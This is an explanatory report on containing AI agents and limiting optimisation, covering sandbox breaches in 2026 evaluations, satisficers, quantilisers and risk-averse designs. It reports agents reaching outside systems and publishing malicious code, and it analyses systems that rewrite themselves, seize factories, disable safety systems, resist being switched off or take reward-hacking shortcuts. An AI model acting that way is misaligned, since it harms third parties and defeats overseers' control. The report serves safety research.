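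OpenAI's technical report draws a more modest lesson, that developers should assume any single control may fail and should surround it with others. The benefit depends on whether the controls fail independently. Suppose three controls each miss one attempt in 100. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss about one attempt in a million. But if all three rely on the same package store, one flaw in the store could defeat them all. OpenAI's sandboxes had this weakness. Each one isolated its agent, but they shared a service through which the agents could influence one another. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that AI assistants used separately by different people could influence one another in the same way through email or shared documents.

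Other layers of protection can limit what an agent is allowed to do once it reaches a resource. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, wants developers to control both this and whether the agent can reach the resource at all. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software setup that it uses in its products reduced its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the event, but it shows how much protection a developer may give up when it removes these layers to measure a model's full ability, often in the tests that most need a strong box.

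Third parties ran some of the layers of defence that worked in 2026. The public registry where Mythos 5 published its package automatically removed it after about an hour. The software maintainer rejected the malicious code, and Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Developers cannot count on such help, since the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing.

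### What isolation costs

Cutting every connection would have contained these agents, but it would also have made some of the work impossible. OpenAI says that certain tasks needed web browsing or software packages, and that its controls balanced security against usefulness. AISI allowed access because a test may make a model look safer than it is if the agent lacks the tools a human attacker would have. The developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of such tests against their risk.

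Isolation can also give an agent a reason to look for a way out. The tasks that led to the problems at OpenAI in May depended on files that the agents could not reach from their sandboxes, so blocking the internet had left them no approved way to complete the tasks. A strict sandbox is safer if someone first checks that the agent can do its task inside it. AISI is adding such checks.

The loss of speed is easier to see. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and adopted a new rule for alerts. Its monitors should now raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. How much this rule slows work depends on how many false alarms take more than half an hour to clear. If it had applied on 27 June, it should have stopped the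 test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because that day's alarm was real.

Developers can reduce the drawbacks of isolation by choosing connections case by case. OpenAI now limits its riskiest tests to a service that supplies stored copies of online material, with no access to the live internet. Internet access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests, but AISI will require its staff to justify it each time. A developer could go further and copy the necessary software into each sandbox before the run, which would remove the need for a shared store. This would be a minor limitation in a test like ExploitGym, where the designers know roughly which tools an agent needs, but a much greater one in open-ended research, where the agent may need a package or a paper that nobody thought to include.

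## Satisficers: systems that stop at good enough

Satisficing is a proposal to make a system optimise less hard, which cutting its connections does not do. The economist Herbert Simon used the idea in 1956 to explain how people and animals make decisions. They rarely have the information or the time to find the best option, so they take one that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, might set a price in advance and accept the first offer that meets it.

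Taylor and colleagues report that Bostrom later suggested building AI systems that satisfice expected reward. A house seller stops looking partly because looking takes effort, but a capable AI system could compare many plans with little effort. Any mildness in the system must therefore come from the rule it follows.

### A cap and a threshold

People use the word "satisficer" for two different designs. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) mentions both, and several disagreements in the comments under the post arose because readers had different designs in mind.

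Suppose the task is to make ten paper clips. One design caps the score at ten, so an eleventh clip adds nothing, but still maximises the expected score. The other, a true satisficer, counts every clip but accepts any plan whose expected number of clips reaches a threshold, here nine.

Capped maximiser: choose the plan with the highest E[min(clips, 10)]

Satisficer: accept any plan with E[clips] ≥ 9

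| Plan | Expected clips | Expected capped score | Capped maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten clips in the ordinary way, with a 95% chance of success | 9.5 | 9.5 | Ranks it third | Accepts |
| Do the same with guards and repeated checks, for a 99.9% chance | 9.99 | 9.99 | Ranks it second | Accepts |
| Seize every factory and make 10³⁰ clips, with a 99.99% chance | About 10³⁰ | 9.999 | Ranks it first | Accepts |
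| Take a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ clips | 10 | Almost 0 | Ranks it last | Accepts |

The capped maximiser seizes the factories for the same reason that the car painter kept working. The cap removes the reward for extra clips, but the system still gains by becoming more certain that it has reached the cap. More generally, according to Arbital, a system will use up all the energy it can reach if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes one more erg (a very small amount of energy).

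Penalising the system for effort would give it a stopping point, because the penalty for another check would eventually outweigh the value of the added certainty. But the designers would then need a penalty that covered everything people would mind losing. If it left out the factory owners' interests, seizing the factories might incur only a small penalty.

### What the threshold leaves open

The satisficer accepts all four plans in the table. Applying the threshold to the capped score would rule out the gamble but not the seizure. Lowering the threshold would not help either, since a plan that makes 10³⁰ clips passes any threshold that an ordinary plan passes.

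Which plan the system carries out therefore depends on how it searches. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 per cent certainty. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and if that plan meets the certainty requirement, the system can stop searching and carry it out. They note that Bostrom acknowledges this flaw. An extreme plan might well come up early because it can be simpler to describe than one that specifies when to stop.

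A designer could make the system consider simple, familiar plans first, but the threshold doesn't require this. Arbital points out that at many steps in its reasoning, a system could take the highest-ranked solution just as easily as it could pick a good one at random, as a quantiliser does.

The threshold can also be too high for any ordinary plan to reach. In ExploitGym, for example, a satisficer that needed a flag from an impossible task would have had as much reason as a maximiser to look for one elsewhere.

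### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

Armstrong argues that a satisficer may not remain one. He compares an agent that maximises a score U with an otherwise identical agent that satisfices it:

E[U | the agent maximises] ≥ E[U | the agent satisfices]

This holds because the maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, while the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. Armstrong allows for an exception where other agents punish maximisers. Otherwise, if a satisficer could reach its threshold by some strategy, a maximiser in its place could too, so becoming a maximiser is an acceptable action for the satisficer. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, the rewrite is also easier.

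The word "want" in the post's title is too strong for most cases, because a satisficer with several acceptable plans has no reason to prefer rewriting itself to the others. The argument only works if the system's search includes changes to itself and finds them at least as easily as a direct plan. A system with a wire-bending machine beside it would probably think of using the machine first, but a system looking for a new drug might find it easier to design a better researcher than to find the drug directly.

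A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer's only acceptable choice is to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer on a game show, needs an expected 9 paper clips and takes the first offer that satisfies her. A coin toss decides whether she leaves with 8 clips or plays another round. In that round, the host offers her 9 clips, then 10 if she refuses.

If she stays a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

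If she becomes a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second plan reaches her threshold, so she rewrites herself before the toss. She could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy at the start, including a commitment to refuse the 9 clips, but in this game she would then act just like a maximiser. With a threshold of 8.5, she would not need to rewrite herself or commit to a strategy in advance.

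Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing and would build another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximiser. Forbidding it to change its own code would not solve this, because it could write a separate program to gather resources, and that program might keep gathering them after the satisficer had what it needed. Whether writing such a program should count as mild depends on how designers measure optimisation.

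Another rule, discussed under Armstrong's post, is that the expected score must never fall below the threshold in future. The system could satisfy this by cutting off its own inputs or switching itself off once the score reached the threshold, since its estimate would never change without new information. Arbital makes an exception for a system that reasons only by fixed, known procedures that never maximise, and that sets up nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator to work for it. Few of the tasks people want a very capable system to do would fit within those limits.

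### Counting the outcomes

A satisficer that never rewrites itself may still favour plans that keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the earlier result about optimal policies also holds for many other ways of choosing.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three outcomes score 10, 5 and 0 in one of the six possible orders. The table compares a maximiser with a satisficer that has a threshold of 5 and picks at random among the acceptable outcomes.

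| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Maximiser's chance of dying | Satisficer's chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The maximiser stays alive in four of the six cases. For each order that leads it to the ghost, swapping the ghost's score with the apple's or the cherry's produces an order that leads it to fruit. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it in this way. They prove that if each setting favouring a smaller group of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements favouring a larger group, at least n times as many settings favour the larger group. For the maximiser in Pac-Man, n is 2.

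The satisficer never favours death. It is indifferent between death and survival in four cases and certain to survive in the other two. Averaged over all six, however, its chance of dying is one in three, the same as for the maximiser or a rule that picks an outcome at random. Changing the satisficer's threshold leaves this average unchanged, because there are two ways to live and one way to die. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

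"Tend" in the paper's title refers to this count across settings. It does not mean that a system seeks more power over time, or that a developer who picks a particular goal will probably get a power-seeking system. Developers do not choose goals by shuffling scores among outcomes, and Thorstad's objection to counting states applies here too.

The result also requires that the system can reach the outcomes. Reaching a randomly chosen outcome is like driving to a randomly chosen destination, which takes more skill than turning the steering wheel at random. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more situations lie outside the first room than inside it, but an older learning method called DQN could not get out, whatever reward it was given. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable methods to be easier to redirect, and so to show the tendency more strongly.

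The theorem need not apply to a rule whose choice depends on something other than expected utility. For example, a system might reject plans that give it more control than it needs, regardless of their expected utility.

### Aiming for a range

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Aspiration-based designs*, take this approach. They replace the satisficer's minimum with a target range, called an aspiration, and use separate safety criteria to choose among the plans that meet it. Suppose the aspiration is an expected total of 95 to 105 paper clips by the end of the day. In outline, the system works like this:

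1. It estimates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could bring about from its current position.
2. If the target range lies between them, it looks for ways to meet it. It can also mix two plans. Following a plan worth 80 clips with a probability of 0.6 and one worth 130 with a probability of 0.4 gives an expected total of 100.
3. It uses the safety criteria to choose among these options.
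4. After acting, it subtracts the clips it has made from the target and repeats the process for the rest of the day.

Working one step at a time matters because a system could not compare every possible plan for a long and complicated task.

The upper limit excludes the plan to make as many clips as possible, which a satisficer would accept. It also excludes handing the job to a clip maximiser. Unlike the squared-error score for the widget maker, the range gives the system no reason to make its output ever more predictable, because an expected total of 100 is good enough however much the actual number varies.

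That tolerance has a drawback, because a one-in-a-billion chance of 100 billion clips also has an expected total of 100, as does a plan to seize a factory and make exactly 100 clips there. The range limits only how much the system produces on average, so the safety criteria have to rule out dangerous plans. Candidates include penalties on how many future states the system could reach, or on how much influence its actions would give it. The first is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so a practical system would need an approximation, which could contain mistakes. The designers present aspirations as a possible part of a safe system and don't claim that they would be enough.

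### Modest goals and conflict with people

A limited goal can still bring a system into conflict with people. A system with the goal of making only a few trillion paper clips would need a great deal of steel, and people would probably try to switch it off. Its surest way to finish might then be to remove their ability to interfere.

A threshold weakens this incentive without removing it. Suppose a painting system needs a 95 per cent chance of success and has a 97 per cent chance after allowing for the risk of being switched off. It can leave the switch alone, whereas a maximiser would try to gain the other 3 per cent. But if people become more suspicious and its chance falls to 90 per cent, the satisficer has to act to raise it. A reader of Armstrong's post suggests that a satisficer might make small requests that people would probably grant, rather than attempt a takeover, which would provoke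 opposition.

Proponents of the aspiration-based approach reply that a system should refuse a task that would interfere with other people's foreseeable goals, and that people should review the plans of the most powerful systems. These measures would probably stop the order for trillions of clips. They would be less reliable for a task whose harm became clear only later, and the reviewers would face the same difficulty as people judging an oracle's plan for an epidemic.

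### Risk-averse AIs

Another approach is meant to limit the danger from a system whose goals conflict with people's. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to prefer a guaranteed modest gain to a gamble on a very large one. Developers would then pay the systems for their work, in money or computing time, so that even a misaligned system would have something to lose by rebelling.

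The proposal recommends constant absolute risk aversion, in which an agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich it already is. The running example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Utility is about 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $394, and it never quite reaches 1, even if the system owns the universe. A sure $40 is worth 0.33 to such a system and an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0.32, so it takes the $40.

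Now suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Its expected utility from rebelling is about 0.50. If it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will honour a promise to pay it x dollars, it cooperates when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393

So an offer of $394 is enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that is about 10 cents a day. A system that valued every dollar equally would accept only an offer of more than half the universe, even if it treated the promise as certain.

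This system is still a maximiser, but it approaches a cap gradually, which makes it more stable than a satisficer. Forethought argues that the system would have no obvious reason to abandon its preferences, because they are consistent and other agents could not exploit them through a series of bad trades. Being offered the same gamble many times would not make the system more willing to take it, because if it dislikes each of several independent gambles, it also dislikes taking all of them together.

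It also has the cap's weakness. Once the sums are large, the choice depends almost entirely on which option is more likely to succeed. A system that put its chance of winning a rebellion at 99.9 per cent and its chance of being paid at 99 per cent would rebel, however much people offered. Forethought accepts that the method would fail for AI systems powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning. It hopes to reach agreements with weaker systems first, paying them to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe.

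A reader objected that this would remove the warning shots, since the only systems to rebel would be those that nobody could stop. Forethought replied that a system's paid admission that it was misaligned would be just as good a warning and do no damage. For this to work, the system must believe the offer, which may be difficult when developers control nearly everything it sees and often test it with fictional scenarios.

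Too much risk aversion causes other problems. A system with a risk-aversion coefficient much higher than 0.01 would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it than work for a 51 per cent chance of $394. A risk-averse system that cared only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good if following it also very slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule that future out. Forethought therefore advises developers against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

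### Training models to be risk-averse

Developers can train a system safely only on small gambles, but the risk aversion it learns has to hold when the prize is control of the world. Forethought cites early experiments in which much of the risk aversion carried over to larger prizes. Researchers trained a small language model on prizes of up to $100 and then offered it hypothetical prizes of astronomical size. Training raised the share of these cases in which it chose the safer option from about 2 per cent to about 70 per cent, but a system that still gambles about 30 per cent of the time would be a weak safeguard.

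Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach a general disposition instead of the right answers to a particular kind of question. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, using the same formula. One copy of a model, with a description in its prompt, acted as the teacher. Another copy, without the description, learned to answer open-ended questions about decisions more as the teacher would. The training left out the multiple-choice gambles that the researchers later used as a test.

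One test question tells the model that it has $70,000 in the bank and offers two gambles:

| Option | Chance of losing $70,000 | Otherwise wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 14% | $28,000 | About $14,000 |
| Riskier | 22% | $890,000 | About $679,000 |

The target agent takes the safer option, giving up about $665,000 on average to reduce its chance of ruin by 8 percentage points. The intended preference is so strong that few people would make the same choice.

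Dhoot and colleagues trained four models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, with 12 descriptions each. On the standard questions, character training did about as well as training on the questions themselves. They then changed the format, for example by embedding the decision in a longer piece of work or asking the model to act through a software tool. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for the other methods. On the Gemma models, the other methods did as well or better. Taking the best of 12 versions also makes character training look somewhat better than it is.

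The larger Gemma model became too cautious and rejected every gamble in a set meant to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. On all four models, descriptions of what the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation.

Training also made all four models favour immediate rewards more. BoMAI and MONA use a short horizon deliberately, but here it was a side effect, and it could make agreements more expensive. A system that discounted future payments at 50 per cent a year instead of 10 would need a daily wage about five times as high. That would still be only about 50 cents, so the unintended change in preference matters more than the cost.

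## Quantilisers: choosing at random among the better actions

A quantiliser picks at random from the better plans, using probabilities that make extreme plans rare. A satisficer's rule, by contrast, does not make an ordinary plan more likely than an extreme one. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes a quantiliser based on human behaviour as a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

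### How a quantiliser chooses

The designers supply a proxy score, a base distribution D and a share q. D gives the probability of each available action, and might describe how likely a person would be to take it. The system then chooses as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by expected proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their combined probability under D reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, it keeps only part of that action's probability.
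3. It draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability it has kept for each.

The table applies this to the car painter, with invented figures. An imitator simply copies D, so its column also gives the base distribution.

| Plan | Chance of a pink car | Imitator | 10% quantiliser | 1% quantiliser | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray one coat on the drive | 90% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
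| Apply primer and two coats in a garage | 97% | 33% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Pay a body shop | 99% | 6.99% | 69.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Seize a paint factory and guard the car | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

The factory and body-shop plans together make up 7 per cent of D. The 10 per cent quantiliser keeps both in full and takes the other 3 per cent from the garage plan. Dividing each kept probability by 10 per cent gives the figures in its column.

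A quantiliser with a q of 100 per cent is an imitator. As q shrinks towards zero, it behaves more like a maximiser, but it can still choose only actions that have some probability under D.

### The limit on hidden costs

A quantiliser divides the probability it keeps for an action by q, and it never keeps more than D gave that action. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a, then

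Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, meaning any harm that the proxy does not register. This cost is never negative, so the same limit applies to its expected value:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) c(a) = E_D[c] / q

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of D for a 10 per cent quantiliser, and at most 100 times for a 1 per cent quantiliser. Unlike an impact penalty, this limit does not require the designers to know what the hidden cost is or how to measure it.

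In the car example, 1 in 10,000 human-like plans is secretly catastrophic. The 1 per cent quantiliser has a 1 per cent chance of picking that plan, the most the limit allows, because the plan also has the highest proxy score. If catastrophic plans were spread evenly through the ranking, the quantiliser would pick one no more often than a person does.

The risk grows as the system makes more choices. If each choice carries an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 choices is about 63 per cent, as in the earlier example of 100 gatekeepers. A person making the same 100 choices would run a risk of about 1 per cent. To keep the quantiliser's total risk to 1 per cent, no more than about one human-like action in a million could be catastrophic.

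### Why the choice has to be random

MIRI reports that quantilising is also the best strategy among those that keep harm low in this sense. To limit every possible hidden harm to 1/q times its level under D, a strategy must take no action more than 1/q times as often as D does, because all of the harm might come from that one action. A quantiliser gets the highest proxy score within these limits by giving the top-ranked action the highest probability allowed, then doing the same for the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

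A system that always took the same action could not offer this protection, even if its objective included a bonus for behaving like a person. It would choose the action with the best combination of score and bonus every time. If people take that action once in a million times, the system makes it, and any harm it causes, a million times as likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that if the possible actions form a continuum, such as the angles of a steering wheel, the loss from always choosing one of them has no limit.

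### When imitation or maximising does better

The argument so far treats every hidden effect as a cost. Carey also allows for hidden benefits, by splitting an action's true performance U* into two parts:

U* = U + I

U is the proxy score, and I is the effect of everything people care about that the proxy omits. Carey calls human demonstrations k-adequate if the average of I across them is at least −k. The reasoning is that a teacher who leaves something out of the written objective should still show it in the demonstrations.

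A strategy's guarantee is its worst average performance across all the hidden effects that fit this condition. If no action's hidden benefit can exceed c, a quantiliser guarantees

E_Q[U*] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

The k/q term is the earlier limit on hidden costs. The last term covers cases in which hidden benefits and harms cancel out in human behaviour but not in the quantiliser's. Suppose 90 per cent of human actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other 10 per cent have a hidden cost of 90, so the average is zero. If the harmful actions also have the highest proxy scores, a 10 per cent quantiliser will choose only those and incur the hidden cost of 90 every time.

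Taylor proved that quantilising, with a suitable q, gives the best possible guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but never good. Carey extended this result to hidden benefits with a known limit and showed that it fails under other conditions. In the table's example, the average hidden loss in the demonstrations is at most 1. The average proxy score is 50 for an imitator, 80 for a 10 per cent quantiliser and 100 for a maximiser, but the maximiser may take actions that people never take.

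| Possible hidden effects | Imitator's guarantee | Quantiliser's guarantee | Maximiser's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited losses, no gains | 49 | 70 | None |
| Losses of up to 30, unlimited gains | 49 | 50 | 70 |
| Losses of up to 60, unlimited gains | 49 | 20 | 40 |
| Unlimited losses and gains | 49 | None | None |

When losses have a limit but gains do not, every action the quantiliser keeps might cause the maximum loss, and the quantiliser would still score lower on the proxy than the maximiser. Carey proves that the best guarantee then always comes from either imitating or maximising. When neither has a limit, only an exact imitator has any guarantee, because human behaviour might combine enormous hidden harms with equally large hidden benefits, and any change in how often the system takes each action could make the harms outweigh the benefits.

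The task determines which condition applies. For a bridge design, we can reasonably assume that hidden effects are mostly harms, since a bridge seldom brings vast unintended benefits. But an agent making decisions across a whole economy could cause great good or great harm through effects nobody can trace. MIRI notes that quantilisers perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

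A guarantee concerns the worst case, so a strategy without one may still do well in practice. If the proxy is so bad that only harmful actions score highly, no value of q helps much, because a small q would select those actions and a large q would improve little on imitation.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilisers on three computer games, giving the system a proxy that differed from the result the designer wanted.

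| Game | Recorded human runs | Proxy | Intended result | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Travel far and stay upright | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's own score | Score highly without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

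For each game, Carey trained a neural network to imitate all the human runs. The quantilisers learned only from the fraction q of runs with the highest proxy scores. The maximisers used reinforcement learning to raise the proxy score. Carey's description of the method gives values of q from 12.5 to 50 per cent, but the caption to the results lists 50, 25, 10 and 1 per cent. The caption's values fit the discussion, which singles out the 1 per cent quantiliser.

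The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three games, and the quantilisers achieved better true performance. In Hopper, the 1 per cent quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation, but quantilisers with a larger q were not much better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory did not predict this pattern. Quantilising came with a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the hidden effect of trapping the ball could only be negative. But in Hopper, the human runs with more forward lean also tended to be better, so the quantiliser had good examples to copy.

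The small amount of data may also have affected the results. One per cent of the runs is about 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. A network trained on four games of pinball may play badly even if all four were excellent. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantiliser, whereas these networks only approximated one and were trained on only a sample of human behaviour. The experiments show that a little selection can avoid the failures of full maximisation in simple games, but they are weak evidence about much more capable systems.

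### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantiliser's safety comes entirely from D. Human behaviour is the obvious choice for D, because people rarely do the bizarre things that a maximiser might. In MIRI's example, a system designed to cure cancer could reduce cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. If D gives that plan a very low probability, a quantiliser is unlikely to choose it, even if its proxy score is very high.

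For the hardest tasks, though, people rarely take actions that would succeed. Suppose that one in a billion human-like research plans would lead to a treatment for Parkinson's disease. To find such a plan reliably, a quantiliser would need a q of about one in a billion. Its risk of causing a catastrophe would then stay below 1 per cent only if fewer than one in 100 billion human-like plans were catastrophic. Some people try to cause harm, so human behaviour is unlikely to be that safe.

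Designers also lack the true distribution of human behaviour, so they would have to train a model on records of what people did, and small errors in the model could become serious. Suppose the model gives a combined probability of 0.1 per cent to actions that no person would take, and these actions score well on the proxy. A system that only imitated people by sampling from the model would rarely choose them, but a 1 per cent quantiliser could choose them up to 10 per cent of the time.

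The other readily available source is an existing AI model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on multi-step tasks. Each task offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check, inferring the answer from nearby data or tampering with a function used in the scoring. According to Paper Notes' summary of the study, DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts 0.6 per cent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 per cent, a rate the summary attributes to reinforcement learning.

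These shortcuts are likely to rank near the top by proxy score. A 10 per cent quantiliser based on DeepSeek-V3 could therefore take one up to 6 per cent of the time, and a quantiliser based on R1-Zero could do so every time. A model with a low rate in one test also may not have a low rate in others. Paper Notes reports that shortcuts became more common as tasks grew longer, and that models with rates near zero started taking them again on harder versions.

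Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the underlying assumption as trusting a class of actions as a whole but not every action in it. They suggest that designers could gradually increase the strength of the selection, but warn that the system might then fail suddenly. In the car example, the quantiliser has a 1 per cent chance of seizing the factory when q is 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance when q is 0.1 per cent. When q is 0.01 per cent, it is certain to do so. A designer who had watched it paint cars normally when q was 1 per cent would have little warning.

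### Handing the job to a maximiser

The base distribution also affects whether a quantiliser would build a maximiser to do its work, as a satisficer might. MIRI argues that a quantiliser can avoid this, because building a maximiser is not a good way to choose at random from the better human-like actions. If people would build a maximiser one time in a million, a 1 per cent quantiliser would do so at most one time in 10,000.

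That protection depends on delegation being unusual. People now give many tasks to AI agents, so writing a program to pursue a goal might be common in a model of current human behaviour. The quantiliser could then choose such actions often without breaking its limit. Designers could remove them from D, but they would need to recognise a maximiser in every form, including an ordinary-looking program that keeps improving its own results.

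Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that a quantiliser would pass its way of choosing on to a successor. The rule gives the quantiliser no reason to, because it only limits how often each action is taken. Whether its successors are quantilisers therefore depends on whether the people it imitates would have built quantilisers.

### Many decisions in a row

The 63 per cent figure is based on the assumption that each catastrophe comes from a single choice. Quantilising one step at a time gives much less protection when harm results from a combination of steps.

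Suppose that ten steps, each harmless alone, would together disable a safety system, and that people take each one independently 10 per cent of the time. The chance that a person takes all ten is one in ten billion. If each step has the highest proxy score when its turn comes, a 10 per cent quantiliser will take all ten. The whole sequence is then ten billion times as likely as it was with a person, even though each step is only ten times as likely.

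The designers could instead treat the whole sequence as one action and quantilise once, which would keep the probability of disabling the safety system to at most one in a billion. But this would make the system much less useful. If the scores of 100 steps are independent and follow a bell curve, choosing each step from the top 1 per cent raises the average score per step by about 2.7 standard deviations. Choosing the whole sequence from the top 1 per cent raises it by only about 0.27, because few sequences of human actions are excellent throughout.

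*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which an agent's reward signal is false in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. A maximiser would stay in the shower. The paper's quantiliser explores every state, then picks one at random from those with a reading of at least δ and stays there. It fixes a minimum score instead of a share of actions, so it resembles a satisficer that chooses at random.

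This works when false readings are rare and good states are common. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most 0.1 per cent of states have false readings, and for any level δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more. With δ at about 0.968, at least 3.2 per cent of states qualify. Even if every false state is among them, the agent has at most a 3.2 per cent chance of picking one. Its average true reward is then at least

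0.968 × (1 − 0.032) ≈ 0.94

Everitt and colleagues show that maximisers may earn almost nothing under the same conditions.

They tested the idea on a small grid. One square gave a reading of 1 but was really worth 0, while one, two or four other squares were worth 0.9. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps. The last column gives the expected result of picking at random among the false square and the good ones and staying there.

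| Good squares | Ordinary learner | Quantiliser, across three values of δ | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantiliser did much better than the ordinary learner, but its results varied widely from run to run because it sometimes settled on the false square. With one good square, it also did worse than a random pick, especially at the higher values of δ.

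Most tasks require an agent to keep moving, so it has to choose among plans instead of places to stay. Picking at random among the highest-scoring plans may not help, because they could all pass through the shower and get their high scores from the same false reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore designed an agent that chooses among plans whose rewards come from separate sets of states. This agent must first evaluate every possible plan, and they describe it as suitable only for theory.

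Some cases may be easier, such as a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Everitt and colleagues note that circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning. A quantiliser that accepted a 20 per cent lower score could choose from many ways of winning, so it would probably race.

### A faster method

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, found an efficient way to quantilise over many steps when the system already knows the possible states, how actions lead from one to another, and the reward for each. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The method compares each policy π with a reference policy σ, such as typical human behaviour, and finds the policy with the highest value of

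E_π[R] − η × max_s Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)

The first term is the expected reward. Z(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s, with later time counting for less, and η sets how cautious the system is. Suppose people spend 0.1 per cent of their time in some state and a policy would spend 5 per cent there. The ratio is 50, so if η is 0.01, the policy's score falls by 0.5.

Only the largest ratio counts because the method is designed for the worst case, where all the hidden harm lies in the state whose share of time has grown most. The method also excludes any policy that enters a state people never reach. Kosoy proves that a computer can find the best policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

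This method could handle the ten-step example if its model included the state "safety system disabled". People almost never reach that state, so a policy that led there would have a very large ratio. If the model left the state out, the method would not detect that the policy had disabled the safety system.

The number of possible states is also a serious obstacle. A room with 100 switches, each on or off, has about 10³⁰ states, far too many to list. The method shows that quantilising is not inherently harder to compute than many ordinary planning problems, but designers would need an approximation for realistic tasks, and the guarantee might not hold for that approximation.

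### Quantilising a language model

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. However, a developer can easily approximate one for short answers from a language model by generating 1,000 answers, scoring them, and returning one of the best ten at random. Each returned answer then takes about 1,000 times as much computation to produce, and a q of one in a billion would be impractical.

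Researchers have run few direct tests of quantilisers, but they have studied a close relative called best-of-N. The system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score, usually given by a reward model, a separate system trained on examples of good and bad answers. Best-of-N satisfies the same limit as a quantiliser with q = 1/N, because it can return an answer only if that answer is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's chance of appearing in a single sample.

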